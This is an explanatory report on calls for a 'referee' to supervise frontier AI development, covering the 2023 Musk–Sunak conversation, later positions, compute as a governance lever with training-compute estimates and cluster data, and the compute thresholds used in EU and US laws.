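# Calls for a "referee" for frontier AI: licensing and monitoring large training runs

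## What did Musk and Sunak agree a referee would do?

Since 2023, some politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have called for an outside body to supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. The proposals range from an observer who may inspect and report to an authority whose permission a company would need before it starts. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, twice called this body a "referee" in November 2023. The second time was in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The BBC reported afterwards that the two had agreed on a referee to watch the supercomputers of the future, but the record of what they said shows a less definite agreement.

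Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A developer makes one in a training run, a long computation that uses data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The run takes place on a compute cluster, also called an AI supercomputer, which consists of many AI chips linked to work on one job. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The resulting model is hard to inspect, and Musk described it to Sunak as "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers". Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the file, so someone has to run it to find out.

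An outsider could supervise this work by monitoring, testing or licensing, and people who call for a referee often don't say which they mean. Monitoring means gathering information about clusters and training runs, such as who has started one and how large it is, without the power to forbid them. Testing means examining the model itself, for instance to see whether it would help someone break into a computer network. Licensing means forbidding an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority permits it. A body that only monitors may not know how dangerous the model from an enormous run is, while one that only tests may have no right to hold back a model it finds dangerous.

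### Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on identifying the risks of AI and building policies to reduce them. Musk told reporters at the summit that the aim was "a framework for insight", in which an independent third party would observe the leading companies and at least sound the alarm if it had concerns (James, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI Safety Summit aims to establish 'third-party referee'*). He said he did not know what fair rules would be, "but you've got to start with insight before you do oversight".

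Insight here means knowing what the companies are doing, and oversight means making them follow rules. Musk had made the same distinction six years earlier. In remarks that Fortune (2017) printed, he argued that government should at least have insight into anything that puts the public at risk, and can then decide what rules safety requires. He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. In 2017 he wanted the government itself to be the observer, but at Bletchley he spoke of an independent third party, and he did not explain who would appoint it, pay for it or give it access to the companies.

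Press accounts differ on how favorably Musk spoke of regulation. Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*, wrote that Musk was concerned that governments would "jump the gun" on rules. James quotes him at greater length, and in that version Musk attributes the worry to people in the AI field and then calls the outcome unlikely. The longer quotation is the better guide, and it fits what he said about regulators the next evening. Villegas also reports that Musk called AI an existential risk, possibly the most pressing one, and doubted that humans could control something far more intelligent than themselves. An observer who can only raise the alarm is a modest request from someone with those beliefs.

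### Lancaster House, 2 November 2023

The second occasion was a conversation before invited guests at Lancaster House in London, a few hours after the summit closed. Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage, according to the BBC's *'There will come a point when no job is needed'*. Guests from the technology industry could ask questions but journalists could not, so no reporter had the chance to ask either man what a referee would do.

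Sunak asked what governments should be doing about the risks. *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, a transcript printed in Skeptic, records Musk's reply that most software does not endanger the public, since a crashed phone app is not a catastrophe, but that "digital super intelligence" might, and government then has a role. His companies deal with regulators of cars, rockets and satellite communications, and he said he disagreed with less than one percent of their regulations. He agreed with people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator that it would be annoying, but he still wanted a referee. He said nobody suggests playing a sports game without one, and that government should do this job for public safety. Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*, reported the central remark in the same words that evening.

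So within a day the referee had changed from an independent third party to the government. The sporting comparison also suggests more power than Musk was asking for, since a football referee can stop play and send players off. When Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough, Musk said that AI was growing in capability at least fivefold a year and that government was not used to moving at that speed. But even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement, he said, "simply having insight and being able to highlight concerns to the public" would be very powerful.

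"Well, hopefully we can do better than that," Sunak answered. He did not say how.

Musk gave no example of publicity restraining an AI company, and his claim is open to doubt. In its favour, governments can quickly set up an observer that has no powers, and companies have less reason to shut it out. Sunak later made a version of this argument, as described below. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes an opposing argument about a more recent plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It says that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can levy heavy fines, and that where that force is missing, the industry captures its monitors. For Musk's claim to hold, an observer must get into the companies, which the first argument addresses, and its presence must then change what they do, which the second addresses.

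Sunak made his most specific request later in the evening, after Musk's remark about inscrutable numbers. Sunak said that nobody quite knows what each new version of a model will be able to do, so governments needed to "get in there while the training runs are being done", before release. Such a referee would be more intrusive than one who examines a finished product, because it would have to know that a run was under way and have access to a model that the company was still training. In the printed transcript, Sunak moves straight on to jobs, and Musk never responds to the point.

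*Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work*, a BBC article reprinted by Fiji One News, reports that the two agreed on a referee "to keep an eye on the super-computers of the future". Only the word "referee" is in quotation marks in the article; the rest is the reporter's paraphrase. The word "supercomputer" does not appear in Skeptic's transcript or in the three-minute extract from the video on Dailymotion.

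Either man could still have used the word, because Skeptic's editors made more than the minor changes they describe. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, quotes Musk calling himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", where the transcript has "somewhat concerned". The transcript also omits an exchange about content moderation on X, Musk's social network, and the remarks on humanoid robots and the need for an off switch that The Irish News (2023) reported. The editors could also have cut a mention of supercomputers.

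The BBC's phrase is a reasonable paraphrase, because Sunak did talk about training runs, which happen on such machines. The claim that the two men agreed is more doubtful. In the transcript, Sunak never took up the word "referee". He didn't respond to the comparison and asked about expertise, and the one time Musk described what the referee could manage without, Sunak said he hoped for more. Both thought that someone outside the companies should look at frontier models and that government should be involved.

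A cartoon about the summit that Musk posted hours before the conversation also gives some reason to wonder how much faith he had in this referee. The BBC described it as showing figures representing Britain, the European Union, China and the United States, who all declare that AI could be catastrophic for humankind while each is privately eager to develop it first.

### The testing agreement

That evening, Sunak could point to a written statement from a session he had chaired in the afternoon with political leaders and AI companies. The UK Government's two-page *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Musk's company, xAI. China was not among them, although it had signed the declaration the day before.

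The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own safety tests. Governments also planned to invest in testing capacity, work towards shared standards and, where safe, share results with countries where a model would be used.

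The text uses the verbs "recognise", "acknowledge" and "plan", and no company commits in it to handing over a model. It contains no deadline or penalty, nothing about what should happen if a model does badly, and no mention of access during training, which Sunak asked for a few hours later. It was not legally binding on the companies. The most tangible result was the AI Safety Institute, a British government body for testing models, now called the AI Security Institute.

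Accounts of how much was agreed have varied. In the UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the agreement historic and said that companies should not "mark their own homework". On stage that evening, he said they had agreed that "ideally" governments should be testing models before release. By 2026 he remembered the companies agreeing to share their models with the new institutes before deployment. The published text best supports what he said on stage. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, pointed to this weakness at the time, saying in the press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

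Stronger measures came up at the summit. According to the chairs' notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on national policy had monitoring and licensing on its agenda, but neither appears in its conclusions. Another group concluded that company safety policies were a baseline and did not remove the need for governments to regulate. The group on loss of control thought that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable. Britain published these notes as chair of the summit and stated that they were not government policy.

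The following table sets the four positions from those two days side by side.

| | Who is the referee? | When does it look? | What can it do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 1 November | An independent third party | While companies work; no stage specified | Observe and sound the alarm |
| Musk, 2 November | Government | Not specified | Tell the public about concerns, even without enforcement |
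| Sunak, 2 November | Government, through its safety institute | During training runs and before release | "Better than that" |
| Testing statement, 2 November | Governments, alongside the developers' own tests | Before and after deployment | Evaluate models and share the results |

None of the four includes a licence, or a threshold for how large a training run or how capable a model must be before the referee gets involved. Nor did anyone settle whether there would be one referee or one per country. Musk told Sunak that safety controls would be pointless if China did not take part, which suggests an international referee. The testing statement suggests national ones, since it has each government oversee the models developed in its own country.

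Critics also objected to who took part in these discussions. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank judged the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance but doubted that the Musk conversation was one. He also reported the view of many civil society groups that powerful companies had co-opted the subject of AI safety, at the expense of present harms such as discrimination. Most of the groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley, where the companies that a referee would supervise took part in the talks.

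### Where the two men have stood since

In August 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a state bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Those duties meant that his support went beyond insight. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it the following month.

By July 2026 Musk had moved far from the idea of government as referee. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises an interview with The Economist in which he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models, with a week or two of early access before release. The companies would also hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Government would act only if a company flagged a problem that was not being addressed. He argued that an official without deep technical understanding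 would find it hard to know "whether something should be released or not".

Sunak had raised almost the same difficulty with Musk in 2023, and Musk answered that government insight would be powerful anyway. The new plan is also hard to reconcile with a talk about xAI, transcribed on Readwise, in which Musk said he wanted "some kind of referee so that it's not just up to companies". Rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to delay a competitor, or to be lenient with one that will soon review them.

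On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Musk's public reply, quoted by Brewster (2026) in *'Dario is right'*, was those three words. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, which is a lot to infer from so short a reply. Musk endorsed the general idea, but he didn't say whether he would accept the essay's specific measures, which include outside evaluators working inside each company.

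Sunak has moved in the other direction. In office he passed no law on AI, and in May 2026 he defended that choice in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said the safety institute was "not a regulator", which was key to winning the companies' trust, as they knew that nobody would use their models "as a stick to beat them". But he no longer thought that goodwill was enough. Anthropic had just restricted the release of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, after talks with the American government. There was no rule on who should make such a decision or which models it should cover.

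Sunak's "bare minimum" was now a threshold for which developers the system covers, and a duty on those developers to submit their models to an expert body that is credible and independent but preferably linked to government. He did not say whether the threshold should be based on computing power. The minimum did not include access during training runs, which he had asked for at Lancaster House. Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, and he acknowledged his role at Anthropic when he praised the company's conduct. In another interview, reported in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), he regretted that as prime minister he had not spoken to the country more about the coming change. He thought AI should be among the handful of priorities that a prime minister drives personally.

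His successors have not passed the law either. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

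## Why would a referee watch computing power?

Neither Sunak nor Musk explained how a referee would learn that a large training run was coming. The usual proposal is to monitor computing power, which the field calls compute. Developers also need data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people to make a frontier model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can observe and control compute more easily than the other three. The paper has nineteen authors, five of them with posts at OpenAI, and not all nineteen endorse every claim in it.

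### Compute compared with data, algorithms and people

The argument rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. By the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling, and only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and manufacturers publish their speeds. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. In 2024, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics chips used in data centres.

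Data and algorithms are information, and once someone has published a method, others can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. People are easier to notice than files, but nobody has a good measure of a researcher's ability, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can track or direct researchers. Sastry and colleagues grade each input, and also the trained model that comes out at the end:

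| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the supply chain has changed somewhat since 2024. Google now owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware. So a referee could no longer rely on Nvidia's sales records alone. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, and the Chinese alternative is still small. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much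 memory for its chips as it could get in China.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished AI models, as with most products, but think such rules are too weak by themselves. Running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it, so copies are hard to find. Criminals or hostile states that steal a model are also unlikely to follow the rules, and a model could do harm inside the company that built it before any release. Sastry and colleagues also warn that supervising compute could threaten privacy and trade secrets and give too much power to whoever controls the chips. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

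Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. From 2010 to 2023 the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months, and developers kept paying for more because the results kept improving. Researchers have described this relationship in "scaling laws", which predict that a model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and weights. These laws are less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Some small, specialised models could also be dangerous, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore defend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and generally not as a way to decide what safety measures a developer must take.

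A referee can apply the filter before the model exists, whereas evaluators need a model to test and nobody can count users until after release. Before the run begins, a developer has to plan how many weights the model will have and how much text it will train on, and those two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute.

### Estimating a run before it starts

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. They usually call the weights parameters, and they measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the standard estimate is

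training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations that the chips perform for each parameter on each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. For each parameter, the chips multiply an input by the parameter and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this takes about twice as much computation because the chips must calculate the effects of changes in both the parameters and the inputs. That adds four operations, for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the same count.

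The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Small errors in the inputs make little difference. *AdditiveLLM* (2025) gives a rounded figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, which makes the answer 3.6 × 10^25.

The formula gives a good estimate for training on short passages but a poor one for very long passages, because it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passages the model reads at once. *CWM* has a formula for this missing computation, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the dimensions of Meta's model. Together they imply that the missing computation adds about 4 percent for passages of 8,192 tokens, but about two-thirds for passages of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model supports.

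A more common mistake would be to judge a model by its total size. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N should count only those. One example in *UberWeb* (2026) is Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's model has almost the same total size but took nearly thirty times as much compute.

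### From a cluster's speed to a run's total

The word "compute" can also refer to how fast a machine works, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). This rate is related to the total number of operations as speed is to distance. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

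Now take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about what an H100 can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips never reach their top speed for a whole run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of it, the time needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws, is as follows:

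- Top speed: 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP/s
- Achieved speed: 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 40 percent, called utilisation, is the least certain number here. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that Meta achieved 49 percent with an earlier Llama model, which would shorten the run to 24 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for two Chinese developers, whose chips exchange data more slowly. At 15 percent the run would take 77 days.

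A rule about a cluster's speed applies to whoever has the cluster, before any training starts, even if the chips will only ever be used to answer users' questions. A rule about the total computation used in training applies to a developer and its model, whichever machines the developer uses. If a referee supervised only the fastest clusters, a developer with 10,000 of the same chips could stay outside the rule and still complete the run in about 290 days. It could also divide the run among several sites. With only a rule about totals, a referee might have to rely on the developer's own report of how much computation it used.

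The two measurements are more useful together, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A referee that knows a cluster's speed can work out which runs are possible there. The cluster in the example would need about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a developer that had rented it for a month could not have completed such a run on it.

### How large the clusters are, and who owns them

No government publishes a full list of large clusters, so the best figures come from researchers who piece together public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, drawing on company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Each system stood on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system of its day. The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20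 percent of the world's capacity, but they think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

In that dataset, the speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, half through more chips and half through better ones. Cost and power needs doubled about every year. Companies' share of the capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. The United States had about 75 percent of the capacity and China 15 percent. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts.

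Musk still has the largest site. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and operates as SpaceXAI. The table lists the five largest sites by computing power in Epoch AI's estimates at the end of November 2026, with the users Epoch AI listed in June. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
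| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40 percent utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months by Epoch AI's count, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts for computing (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

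Epoch AI tracks 99 sites, which could together draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Most of the figures for these sites are inferences. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and estimate their power from the visible cooling equipment unless they know which chips are inside. They then work out the computing speed from the chips that the owner probably installed. About 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In early December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Its method may therefore have missed roughly half of the world's AI compute, much of it perhaps in smaller data centres.

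Most of the known sites are in the United States, with 15 in Texas alone. That partly reflects where Epoch AI has looked hardest, so the number of sites is a poor guide to each country's share of computing power. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters and China 15 percent. The known Chinese sites are much smaller than the American ones. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts another site in the same region at 81,000. But American companies are also building abroad. A site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company G42 will own, could reach 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

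Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This would make a referee's work easier, since five American companies could account for most of the chips. But they might not know what the chips were being used for, because they rent out much of the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus from Musk's company, a direct competitor. It also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems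 that choose what people see on social media.

### How much of the compute goes into final training runs

Even a frontier developer usually uses most of its chips for something other than training its next product. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, artificial training data and models it never released.

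Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The total spending is known, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs from the models' training compute, likely utilisation and the price of renting chips. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

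Serving users also takes a large part of the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between running its products and research and development. If final training runs still made up a tenth of the research and development half, they used around 5 percent of the company's compute.

A referee who saw only the final run would know how much compute went into the released model, but would miss the experiments that showed the company how to build it and any powerful model the company kept for itself. The figure could also mislead the referee about competitors. Denain and Wu argue that a company that learns from the leaders which methods work can skip many of the experiments, and so match a frontier model for a fraction of what the first developer spent. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's does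 not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A referee that supervised whole clusters would see the experiments, along with everything else the chips do. It would then have to distinguish training from answering users, and one run from another. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

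## How does a compute threshold decide which systems are supervised?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a cluster speed, above which a legal duty begins. No referee could examine every training run, so lawmakers use thresholds to pick out the few that matter most. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main ones as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. Laws also differ in which operations they count, when the developer must act and whether the size of the company matters.

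### What the filter is for

Compute works as a filter because of three correlations described by Heim and Koessler. Scaling laws link more compute to smaller errors, models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Each correlation is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society's institutions would cope with an attack. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose very different risks.

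Regulators in other fields also use a simple test to decide where to apply a more thorough one. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out the thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform does not become dangerous at exactly that number.

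Heim and Koessler propose that a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities. The test results would then determine which safeguards it needs. They would require a few urgent precautions before testing, such as protecting the weights from theft, but would let the developer drop these if the model turns out to be harmless. Most AI rules, in their view, should not depend on compute, because a small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can.

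The right level depends on which models a regulator wants to cover. A threshold above the frontier catches only models not yet built, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the frontier also catches models that may already show warning signs. One below the frontier gives a margin of safety but brings in many harmless models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. No developer had then officially reported a model above 10^26. Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU with an official figure above 10^25, although estimates also put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above that level.

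Heim and Koessler add that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, because a crude filter will sometimes catch the wrong models, and those mistakes do more harm when the duties are strict. Legislators have done roughly the opposite. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones, and its duties are heavier. The EU partly makes up for this by letting developers argue that their model was caught by mistake.

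### The thresholds in law

The table lists the main rules, including one that a president rescinded, one that a governor vetoed and one that legislators have only just proposed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Test of the company's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 per second for clusters | None |
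| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP for "systemic risk"; 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million |
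| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development for the heaviest duties |

### Presumptions, fixed definitions and timing

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the compute threshold is classed by default as having "systemic risk", though its developer can contest this. The AI Act's systemic-risk category includes any general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider (the company responsible for the model)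 to argue that "exceptionally" its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of users. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks. A provider with new reasons to contest a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

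California uses a fixed definition instead. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, defines a frontier model as any broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. Developers cannot get an exemption by showing that a model is harmless, and officials cannot add a smaller model that looks dangerous. This makes the law predictable, but any mistake in the definition lasts until the law is changed. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, and the 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce change the American one. An earlier draft of SB 53 similarly let California's attorney general change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, and the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

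To monitor training, a referee needs to learn of a run before it ends. The 2023 order was the most demanding on this point because it required companies to report planned activities as well as current ones. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it. Providers can know this ahead of time because they plan these runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

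SB 53 also covers a company from the first day of a large training run, but it does not require the company to tell the state that the run has begun. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it counts computing power that the developer only intends to use. The public report on the model is due at release. Before then, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. The office might first learn of a new model from one of these summaries or from an accident report. Of current laws, only the EU's clearly gives a regulator the kind of warning it would need to look in during training runs, as Sunak proposed.

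### Which operations count

Developers now train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers also use existing models to write new training material, called synthetic data, which also takes computation.

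Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, because the scaling laws that justify using compute as a filter describe pretraining. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent in any large case they knew of. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring every version would be a great burden. Heim and Koessler accept that these later stages can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would allow for this when setting the threshold, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin. Their argument that fine-tuning adds little compute has weakened since 2024, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

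Neither the EU nor California took this advice. A recital of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the total. SB 53 counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the computation that produced it. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating training data. The three counts are then:

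- Pretraining only: 6 × 10^25
- California's list, read literally: 6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25
- The EU's list: 6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

On this reading the company stays just under California's threshold of 10^26, although by the EU's method of counting it would be over.

The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the 2023 order and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations". Nearly all training uses floating-point numbers today, but that could change, and Heim and Koessler advise the EU to drop the restriction. They also note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They don't think these details are critical while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, since a model near the threshold will soon have successors far above it. The details could still determine whether a particular company's model is covered if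 it is near the threshold.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 define when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses only modify existing models and that small changes should not bring all of a provider's obligations.

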